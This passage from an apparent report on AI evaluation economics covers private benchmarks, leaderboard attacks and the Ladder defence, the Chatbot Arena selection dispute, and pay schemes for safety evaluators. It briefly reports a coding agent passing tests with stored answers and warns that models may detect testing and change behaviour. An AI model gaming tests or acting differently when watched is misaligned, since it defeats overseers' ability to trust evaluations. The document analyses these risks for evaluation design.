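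A worker who dislikes risk will also want higher pay to accept the gamble. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. Hidden weights are most attractive when the worker has only a weak preference between the tasks and the employer badly needs both.

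The developer in Truong and colleagues' model is indifferent to risk, but it still trains broadly in the four-task example because returns diminish. If each unit of training always brought the same gain, the developer would put all its training into the task it thought most likely to be tested. Their theorem would still hold, because U adds up performance across tasks, so strength on one can make up for weakness on another. That seems a poor way to measure safety, because good coding does not make up for a willingness to leak private data. An evaluator that needs balanced performance may have to rely on the developer's dislike of risk, as the employer in Ederer and colleagues' model does. A company whose funding depends on one launch may fear an unlucky draw of test tasks more than a company with many products does.

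### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

Even if an evaluator never publishes its questions, its scores reveal something about the answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to predict hidden labels and can submit many attempts. Kaggle scored each attempt on part of the hidden data and displayed the result.

One attack on a leaderboard requires no skill at prediction. A team submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With s submissions and n hidden labels, the final score beats chance by an amount that grows like √(s/n). In a simulation with 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, the final entry scored much better than guessing on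 those labels but no better on 8,000 others.

Their remedy, called the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a team can get a new score only about 100 times, no matter how often it submits. The upper bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and the simulated attack inflated scores only slightly.

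Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The Ladder changed the rankings very little, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because that competition had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the rule does little harm to an honest leaderboard, but not that it stops real cheating.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) found that adding randomness to the rule improves the guarantee. Halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as much test data under the original rule and about 5.7 times as much under the random one. Extra accounts weaken the protection, because the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds (*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, 2015).

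The Ladder protects the answers to a fixed set of questions. It doesn't stop a developer from really improving at the tested kind of work while ignoring everything else. Truong and colleagues set out to solve that problem, so an evaluator might need both defences.

### Private tests in a simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how private tests might affect a whole market. The simulation has six AI companies, 51 groups of consumers, 13 benchmarks, funders, a regulator and the media. (Dave and colleagues also used it for a small study of evaluators that charge the companies they rank.) Each company has a skill level in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Benchmarks differ in how they weight these areas, and so do consumers. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a company's published score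 and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match the benchmark.

They compared a market in which all the benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. When language models made the decisions for companies, funders and the regulator, private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gaps on those three widened in all ten runs. When fixed rules made the decisions, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

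This happens because the simulation represents a private test by giving the six areas somewhat different weights from the public version. Clinical Reasoning, for example, mostly measures knowledge, but its private version gives less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning. The companies' models are stronger at reasoning because the 13 benchmarks together reward it more than knowledge. Their scores therefore rise, although they serve clinical users no better.

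When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. In the rule-based runs, scoring the same skills with the private weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, and the companies' skills did not measurably change on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The narrowing on most benchmarks is therefore not evidence that secrecy made the companies train more broadly. The rule-based companies could not respond to secrecy itself because they could not see which benchmarks were private. The companies run by language models might have responded, but Dave and colleagues did not separate that effect from the effect of the changed weights.

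Like the MMLU-Pro experiment, this study leaves the central prediction of *Strategic Evaluation* untested. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, and the details depend on their assumptions. When they measured satisfaction only among the consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed direction. But they identify a separate danger, that a private test may not measure what its name suggests.

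### Mistakes, noise and guesses

Outsiders see only the scores, so they would struggle to notice such a fault and cannot find wrong answer keys or badly written questions. Truong and colleagues concede that private benchmarks can make evaluators less accountable. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that evaluators publish their procedures while keeping live questions secret. An evaluator could, for example, explain how it writes and reviews its tasks, but publishing the weight it gives to each topic would reveal what Truong and colleagues want to hide from developers. Publishing old tasks would let outsiders check them, but would also cause the leak that m measures. An outside auditor, perhaps one assigned at random, could inspect everything in confidence.

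Noise is a more immediate problem for people who use the scores to choose a model. Suppose one model is five points better than another and results vary between tasks by 20 points, as before. If the evaluator draws ten tasks separately for each model, the worse one will come out ahead about 29% of the time. With 50 tasks each, this falls to 11%. The evaluator can reduce the error without revealing more tasks by giving both models the same ones, so that an easy draw helps them equally. But some evaluators have few tasks to spare. METR was already short of long tasks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and drawing only a few of them would have made its estimate even less certain.

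A developer may also guess what a private test will contain. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued that private benchmarks make contamination (training on the test's own questions) "impossible by design". That may be true of the exact questions, but a developer can still train on similar tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training tasks may closely resemble held-out ones, and that some leading evaluation platforms also serve as training platforms. A developer that trains on such a platform may have a good idea of which tasks the evaluator will draw. The better its guess, the more closely its training can match what it would do for a published test.

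The model might recognise the test too. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn that test results become uninformative if an AI system can tell testing from real use and adjusts its behaviour. Hiding the choice of tasks from the developer does not prevent this, because the model sees each task when it takes the test.

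## A leaderboard and the firms it ranks: Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, in 2023. Its users write new questions every day, so there is no fixed list to keep secret. The researchers later turned it into a company, LMArena, now called Arena, which sells testing to the firms it ranks. In 2025 a group of critics reported that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. The operators replied that this had hardly any effect. The two sides' estimates differ widely, mostly because they measured different things.

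### From votes to a ranking

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which sports and video-game rankings also use. It gives each AI model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

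The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most likely. The published score is the logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its votes against the other model, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

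### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of 2 million votes with the team's own observations of the site, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. More than half of the team worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model was appearing less often than its rivals.

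Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names. A developer could run several variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those it dropped. Singh and colleagues identified the makers by asking the models who had built them. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

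These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. They also probably overstate Meta's usual activity, since the period led up to a launch. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the paper's claims but not the figure of 27.

The large developers also received more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that 20.4% went to OpenAI's models and 19.2% to Google's, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Private variants brought their developers more prompts too. Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

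Retiring models can also distort the ranking. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that conditions stay the same, but English fell from over 80% of Arena's prompts to nearly 50% in less than two years. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the older mix of prompts. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and retired one halfway through such a shift, the order of all four changed.

The Leaderboard Illusion reports an experiment on how much Arena's data might help a developer. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an AI judge in place of voters. Against one of Meta's Llama models, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% copy 42.7% and the 70% copy 49.9%. Scores on MMLU,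 a test of general knowledge, did not improve.

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it does not show how far a model would climb on the live leaderboard. But ArenaHard's results track Arena's rankings closely, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. The data probably help, though nobody outside the large developers knows how much those developers have used them.

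### The arithmetic of choosing the best

Suppose a developer enters N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score differs from μ by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ (the standard error). If the developer publishes only the highest score, its expected value is

μ + c(N) σ,

where c(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two variants, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 27 variants, the published score should therefore be about two standard errors too high, even though no model has improved. (A common approximation, √(2 ln N), gives 2.57 for 27 variants, which is too high.)

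The standard error σ is about 347/√n points after n votes, if the model faces equally strong opponents whose scores are already well established and there are no ties. The expected inflation, in points, is as follows.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
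| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

LMArena ran its own simulation from real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The table gives 14.3 for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

Singh and colleagues got a much larger gain in their simulation, where testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. In an earlier version, the gain was about 100 points from ten variants, and LMArena complained that this figure depended entirely on a spread the researchers had picked. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of 27 points. Sampling error alone would produce that much spread only if each variant had about 170 votes. Most of the spread in this simulation probably comes from real differences in quality between the variants.

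LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a lucky score, which is a statistical error, from picking a better model, which is part of what a benchmark is for. If the variants' true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the best measured score exceeds the family's average by c(N)√(τ² + σ²). A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this excess is real and the rest is luck. If τ were 10 points and each of 27 variants received 3,000 votes, the winner's score would be 23.7 points above the average, of which 16.9 would be real and 6.8 luck.

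The real part of the gain can still mislead people who use the ranking, because it reflects what Arena's voters prefer, and their tastes are particular. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. As with ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks, pleasing these users may not mean doing better work. The comparison between developers also becomes unfair if only some of them choose from many variants. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way. They add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

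In a small test on the live site, Cohere entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, and choosing the better of two such scores gains about six points on average. The test therefore reveals no fault in the scoring, but it shows that chance alone can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

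### The operators' reply

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could enter as many public and private variants as it liked, as long as there was capacity, and that large labs entered more because they built more. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it had always published results only for models the public could use. It showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

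LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those tests were part of Singh and colleagues' own experiment, which weakens the figure as evidence of equal treatment. They say Cohere had never tested privately before.

One disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena said the paper reported open models' share of the data as only 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models such as Llama separately. Together the two groups come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

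LMArena announced three changes. It would state that every developer may test several variants before release, and it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score would count as "provisional" until users had cast 2,000 votes after the release.

The threshold for the provisional label is lenient, since picking the best of ten variants inflates a score about three quarters as much as picking the best of 27. The label may also come off too early. If the old votes stay in the calculation, fresh votes dilute the bias but don't remove it, although LMArena says the bias quickly goes to zero as fresh votes arrive. A score based on 2,000 votes from before the variant was chosen and 2,000 from after keeps about half of its original inflation. LMArena did not agree to publish every score or to limit the number of variants.

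Developers could test many variants and leave most of the scores unpublished. A few large developers did this far more than the others, and their models received a large share of the data. Rules that are open to everyone can still favour companies with many variants to enter, especially if smaller companies don't know about the rules. LMArena's promise to spell out the permission suggests that its earlier policy was unclear about it.

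There is no comparable evidence that the operators meant to favour large developers. Singh and colleagues think some of the problems may have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large companies, but they accuse the developers of willingly gaming the scores. The number of variants doesn't prove this, because a developer has to compare candidates before a launch anyway.

### Selling tests to the firms on the leaderboard

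Grants and donations paid for Chatbot Arena at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. The project became a company in April 2025. SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025) reported its first funding round in May, a few weeks after the critics' paper appeared. LMArena promised in its own announcement to always be neutral and open.

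That September it began selling an evaluation service to AI developers and other businesses, which pay for detailed results from its users' votes. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its value in October at $3.1 billion.

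The practices that Singh and colleagues documented came before this service, so its fees cannot explain them. There is also no evidence that a payment has changed anyone's rank. But the research firm Sacra notes that customers pay according to how much they test, so Arena now has a financial reason to avoid rules that would make developers test less.

### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

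Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to study this kind of dependence, which they call evaluator capture and compare to credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. They made the evaluator a company that earns money from investors and from the developers it ranks. For a small fee, a developer could submit up to ten entries per round to each benchmark and keep the best score. Developers who paid also got early information about new benchmarks, which moved their beliefs about the scoring weights 70% of the way towards the true values. Only some developers had money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

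Dave and colleagues compared this market with the ordinary one in two pairs of runs in which language models made the decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction was wider in this market by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Even if the paid evaluator made no difference, the gap would be wider in both pairs about a quarter of the time. The developer most focused on safety gained eight percentage points of market share on average, which Dave and colleagues attribute to its access to extra submissions. It also spent a smaller part of its budget on safety.

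The effect on competition was even less clear. Market concentration fell slightly in both of these pairs but rose in 30 pairs of runs with rule-based companies, and neither result is statistically established.

The wider gap is almost built into the model, since keeping the best of several noisy scores raises the published score by definition. Dave and colleagues also removed the usual delay before scores appear, so that the mechanism would have its full effect. More importantly, the simulated evaluator sells extra attempts and information but never adjusts a result to please a client, and it has no competitors and no reputation to lose. The study therefore cannot show whether paid evaluators become lenient, or whether fear of losing the public's trust keeps them honest.

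Dave and colleagues draw no conclusions about real markets from the size of these effects. But the study suggests a hypothesis worth testing, which is that an evaluator can distort a ranking through the services it sells, even if it scores every entry honestly. Arena's records of private tests could help settle this if the company released them.

### Remedies and their costs

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every submission's score permanently. Readers would then know how many attempts a developer made to get a high score, and developers could no longer hide low scores. But the highest of 27 published scores would still be about two standard errors too high, and readers would have to correct for that themselves. Developers would also have to reveal results for models they never released, and might respond by testing less.

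They also propose a cap on private variants, for example three at a time for each developer. Choosing the best of three inflates a score by 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. The cap would have to cover a whole launch, because otherwise a developer could test three variants, drop them and enter three more. In the earlier example, choosing from three variants instead of 27 cuts the gain from luck from 6.8 points to 2.9, but it also cuts the real gain from 16.9 points to 7.1. If the cap included paid tests, Arena would also lose revenue.

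Arena could instead correct for selection by discarding the votes that a developer used to choose its variant and ranking the model only on votes cast afterwards. This removes the expected inflation however many variants the developer tried, and the developer can still find its best model. But it takes time, because a standard error of 6.3 points requires about 3,000 new votes, which Arena would have to collect just after a launch, when interest in the ranking is high. Subtracting c(N)σ from the score would be faster, but it assumes the variants are equally good. In the same example, it would remove 12.7 points when only 6.8 were due to luck.

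New votes seem to be the best way to correct lucky scores, but they don't address unequal access to data. To make access more equal, Singh and colleagues recommend a rule that Arena's own researchers once proposed, which picks the pairs of models whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking. Users would probably see weak models more often under this rule, and some might stop voting.

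## Paying evaluators for what they catch or docking them for what they miss

Private tests could distort Chatbot Arena's ranking even though its users' votes were genuine. An evaluator that writes its own reports can simply report something false. It may call a dangerous model safe so that the developer hires it again, or skip the expensive tests and say that it found nothing. Whether this is profitable depends on how the evaluator is paid. Most of the work on that question is theoretical, and some of it concerns buyers and sellers other than AI developers and evaluators.

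### The price of a false report

Suppose an evaluator gains G from a false report. With probability p somebody discovers the falsehood, and the evaluator then loses L. If it cares only about its average income, it will tell the truth when

p × L ≥ G.

L covers everything the discovery costs the evaluator, including fines, lost contracts and the original gain if it has to pay that back.

Suppose a lenient report wins a renewal worth $2 million in profit, and outsiders expose one false report in ten. To deter lying, L then has to be at least $20 million. A large accounting firm could lose that much, but a start-up with $3 million in assets would go bankrupt first, so a $20 million fine deters it no more than a $3 million one. Its average loss from lying is only $300,000, and fines would deter it only if outsiders exposed at least two false reports in three.

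Another approach bases the penalty on the harm done. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) applies it to employees who approve work done with AI, and sets the fine so that the chance of an audit times the fine equals the damage from a defective delivery. An employee who faces that fine will knowingly approve bad work only if the gain exceeds the damage. This rule would be even harder on a small AI evaluation firm. If a dangerous model did $50 million of damage and the chance of an audit were 10%, the fine would be $500 million.

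### Bounties and vigilant pay

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. Competition among the regulators is supposed to produce better tests. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han asked how a government should pay such regulators if it cannot tell the careful ones from the careless ones.

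The model has 50 regulators, 50 companies and a government that only sets the regulators' pay. Each regulator first chooses between good tests, which cost it 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and poor tests, which cost nothing extra and catch no one. The companies see this choice, then race in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator has good tests.

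In the main example, a company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Two safe companies earn 49 each on average and two unsafe ones 30 each, so both do better if both are safe. But a safe company that races an unsafe one loses and earns −1. A regulator with good tests forces any company it catches skipping safety to slow to half the safe speed, which raises the safe company's average earnings against an unsafe rival to 39.

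Bova and colleagues call the range of risks where this conflict arises the dilemma zone. If (1 − risk) × speed is below 1, companies as a group do better when all are safe. Without oversight, however, they settle on safety only if that product is below about 1/3. (The paper prints both inequalities the wrong way round.) At a speed of 1.5, the zone covers risks from 33% to 78%.

The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under bounty pay, a regulator earns 1.2 units for catching unsafe conduct and otherwise nothing. Under vigilant pay, it receives 1.2 units, but the government takes them back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct.

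| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties, good tests lose money in every row. In the middle row, a bounty above 1.67 would make them profitable, but only while companies stayed unsafe. Once companies notice the good tests, they behave safely, and the regulator has paid for tests that no longer catch anyone. If poor tests caught a few companies, a larger bounty would even make poor tests more attractive, because a regulator using them would still have unsafe companies to catch.

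Vigilant pay reverses the result in the bottom row. A regulator with good tests deters unsafe conduct and keeps its payment, while one with poor tests lets unsafe companies through and loses it. If good tests cost k more than poor ones, and poor tests catch a share q of unsafe companies, the regulator will invest when the payment g satisfies

g > k / (1 − q²).

The square appears because the regulator must catch both competing companies to keep its money. With k = 1 and q = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. A flat fee that the government never takes back has no such effect, because it raises good and poor regulators' profits by the same amount.

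Bova and colleagues then let regulators and companies copy their more successful peers, with an occasional random change of strategy, and calculated how often each combination would occur in the long run. With bounties, regulators used poor tests and companies acted as if unregulated. With vigilant pay, many regulators in the dilemma zone invested in good tests and companies became safer. Some regulators still did not invest because, as the top row shows, poor tests earn 1.2 and good ones only 0.2 once companies are safe out of habit. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe conduct can return.

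Vigilant pay also gives regulators no reason to invest when companies will be unsafe regardless. Bova and colleagues count this partly as an advantage, because it limits oversight where companies and their customers would gain more from speed. They calculate that a government regulator that always used good tests would deter all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone but cause far more over-regulation outside it. They accept that larger payments make sense if a disaster would also hurt outsiders. In this example, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to keep regulators investing when companies never change their conduct.

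The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), calls the regulators "auditors" and the bounties "adversarial incentives". It adds that paying auditors helps less in a market of about ten AI companies, which is closer to the situation of the most advanced developers.

### Finding what the regulator missed

The government in this model always learns of a miss. Suppose instead that it discovers only a share m of them. When companies adapt to their regulator, poor tests that catch nobody then earn (1 − m)g on average and good tests earn g − k, so the regulator invests if

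m × g ≥ k.

This is the truthful-reporting inequality again, with the money saved on tests as the gain and the forfeited payment as the loss. With the payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover 83% of misses. If it discovered 10%, the payment would have to be ten times the extra cost of good tests. A company might also reward its regulator for approving its system, and the payment would then have to outweigh that reward too. Bova and colleagues warn of this kind of regulatory capture but do not include it in the model.

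They acknowledge that vigilant pay requires a government that understands the newest AI systems and can monitor companies independently. Waiting for accidents would be a poor way to find what evaluators missed, since many dangerous abilities may never cause a visible accident. The government could instead order independent repeats of randomly chosen tests, as researchers have tried with pollution auditors in India.

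A regulator can also miss an unsafe company despite testing in good faith. Even the good tests in the model overlook 40% of unsafe companies, and few firms would enter a business where one such miss could ruin them. Bova and colleagues would take the payment back only when the regulator should have caught the problem. That is fairer, but it requires the government to judge the quality of the testing, which it could not do at the start.

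The model leaves out false alarms. In practice, a regulator that loses money only for misses could protect itself by calling every system dangerous. Bounties make this even more tempting, because the regulator earns money from each alarm. Bova and colleagues point out that regulators might fake or exaggerate findings, especially when companies are behaving well. They add that a reputation for catching companies can work like a bounty if it brings in future contracts. Under either kind of pay, the government has to check alarms as well as clean reports.

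### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Repeating every test would catch more errors, but it could cost as much as the original work. Adaptive contracts use a cheap check to decide when to buy an expensive one. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) designed them in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* for customers who cannot see whether an AI provider used the model they asked for or a cheaper one. A government that cannot see how carefully an evaluator worked faces much the same problem.

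A cheap check is usually less accurate, and the buyer has to make up for that with higher pay. Suppose that good work costs c more than poor work, and that it passes a check with probability a, compared with b for poor work. A bonus w for passing will motivate good work if

w ≥ c / (a − b).

If good work passes 90% of the time and poor work 30%, the bonus has to be 1.7 times the extra cost of good work. If the pass rates are 60% and 50%, it has to be ten times the extra cost. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) prove a more general version, in which the provider has many models and the buyer does not know exactly what they cost.

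Accurate checks cost money. *Clause for Concern*, an earlier paper on the same idea by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, describes a customer who can see for free whether a program compiles, then pay a human expert to read it. It also gives an example in which the work is worth 2 and good effort and the inspection each cost 1, so the customer gains nothing from the deal.

Saig and colleagues tested adaptive contracts on existing data from three OpenAI models that had answered 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive check was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, which cost 30 cents. They assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for any long answer without a human comparison. Every short answer went through the comparison, and the customer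 paid 47 cents for those that won.

This made it profitable for the provider to use GPT-4o, the best and most expensive of the three models. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers were short, so inspection cost about 3 cents per answer instead of 30. The customer gained a net $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of the samples, and by 1.5% to 21% in most of those.

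They concede that a provider may be able to game naive criteria such as length, and their own contract is an example. GPT-4o earns about 5 cents per answer under that contract. If the provider made every answer short, and those answers won as often as GPT-4o's short answers do now (46%), it would earn about 22 cents per answer. The customer would then have to inspect everything, and the gain of $1.00 would shrink to about 40 cents. The real win rate might be lower because some questions need a long answer, but the provider still has a strong reason to try shortening its answers.

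Saig and colleagues think code is safer because it is very hard to pass unit tests without writing a correct program. This is too optimistic, since a coding agent passed 97% of a compiler's visible tests with a table of stored answers. In their own coding example, a customer runs two tests and may then pay for eight more. If the extra tests are cheap, it is best to run them only when the program passes both of the first two. If they cost more, it is best to run them only when it fails both, and above a certain price it is best not to run them at all. A regulator that followed up only on alarming reports would save money, but it would never recheck the clean reports, which is where a lenient evaluator's errors would be.

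Random inspection could save more. If a customer checks one answer in a hundred and pays a hundred times the bonus, the provider's average reward stays the same while the cost of checking falls by 99%. In theory the customer could keep raising the bonus and checking less often without limit, but nobody could afford such bonuses, and a risk-averse provider would refuse the deal. Saig and colleagues propose, among other restrictions, that an inspection may only reduce the payment. The provider then cannot lose more than its fee, much as the start-up could not lose more than its assets.

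### Paying for shared information

Some schemes compare reports instead of relying on an expensive check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains this approach, called peer prediction, which scores each participant by how much its report helps predict what others say. If two evaluators examine the same model separately, their honest reports should share details that reports on different models would not.

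Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, have an AI critic read pairs of reports and judge whether both describe the same source. The score is

share of true pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs rejected − 1.

If the critic recognises 90% of the true pairs and rejects 85% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.75. Vague reports that would fit any source get scores close to zero. An evaluator cannot raise its expected score by distorting its findings, because altering a report cannot add information about what the other evaluator saw.

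A small calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and two evaluators working independently each judge 90% of models correctly. If their reports contain only a verdict, a perfect critic would give these scores.

| How the evaluators report | Score |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.32 |
| One calls half of the models it finds dangerous safe | 0.16 |
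| One calls every model safe | 0 |
| One reverses every verdict | 0.32 |
| Both follow the same coin toss for each model | 0.50 |

The score penalises an evaluator that hides some of its findings, but not one that reverses them all, because a reversed verdict is just as informative to someone who knows about the reversal. An evaluator that rates every model one grade too high would also escape a penalty if the scale had a higher grade available for even the best models. This is a serious gap, because a developer might want to hire a uniformly lenient evaluator.

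The last row shows the risk of collusion. Two evaluators that ignore the models and follow the same coin toss score higher than two honest ones, since honest evaluators sometimes disagree by mistake. They may not even need a secret agreement, because their reports will have plenty in common if both copy details from the developer's documents. Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee does not cover this kind of coordination. They also did not test participants that pad their reports with details from the source to increase the overlap. A regulator could keep the evaluators' identities secret from one another, but that would be difficult in a field with few evaluators.

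Robertson and Koyejo tested individual distortion by having GPT-4o-mini write translations, summaries and peer reviews either faithfully or with deliberate faults. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one faulty text, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was between 70% and 77% for translation and summarisation, but only 54% for peer reviews of scientific papers, the closest of these tasks to an evaluator's report. When they added meaningless patterns to one set of summaries, the figure stayed above 70%, but the scores rose slightly.

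The scheme also gives an evaluator little reason to look for dangers that nobody else will find, because a new finding has nothing to match in the other report. Robertson and Koyejo say their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

### What each form of pay invites

Each way of paying an evaluator makes some kind of bad work profitable.

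| Form of pay | What it invites | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Doing as little testing as possible | A buyer who can judge the work |
| Pay that depends on a favourable result | Leniency | No good use in safety testing |
| Bounty for each catch | Exaggeration, and neglect once catches dry up | Checks on alarms, and unsafe conduct that persists |
| Pay held back and docked for misses | False alarms, and avoiding difficult cases | Someone who discovers misses |
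| Liability for harm | Excessive caution, or recklessness in firms with little to lose | Proof of who caused the harm, and enough assets |
| Pay for shared information | Copying and collusion | Several evaluators that work independently |

The pricing of AI services involves similar trade-offs. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that payment per token (a word or piece of a word) rewards wordiness, while a subscription rewards the provider for cutting spending on quality. An evaluator that bills by the hour or charges a fixed fee has much the same temptations. But a fixed fee gives it no direct reason to prefer one finding to another, unless the client decides whether to hire it again. As in the multitask model, bounties for catches that are easy to count draw effort away from dangers that are harder to find.

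Deferred pay helps a small evaluator make a credible promise, because it can forfeit money it has not yet received. Waiting also gives outsiders more time to discover a false report. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each year, the total chance is 41% after five years and 65% after ten. To deter a false report that would gain the evaluator $2 million, a regulator would have to hold back $20 million for one year, $4.9 million for five or $3.1 million for ten, ignoring interest. A start-up would struggle to pay its staff while it waited. The yearly chance of discovery may also fall quickly for AI models, since few people will keep studying a model after its developer replaces it.

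The effect of a payment scheme depends on who can end the contract. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies AI providers whose customers can leave at any time. Suppose the customer pays only if every task succeeds, but leaves after the first failure. The provider then never gets paid, so it has no reason to use a good model. Paying per success can also fail if the customer leaves after the first success. In one comparison, the better model cost 3.4 times as much per attempt but succeeded only 1.2 times as often, so the provider would earn more by trying repeatedly with the cheaper model.

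Their solution is to settle the payment when the contract ends, based on how much more likely the whole record of results is with the good model than with the cheap one. This assumes that the customer honours the final payment. If a developer could cancel an evaluator's deferred fee after an unwelcome finding, the fee would reward leniency, so a third party should hold the money.

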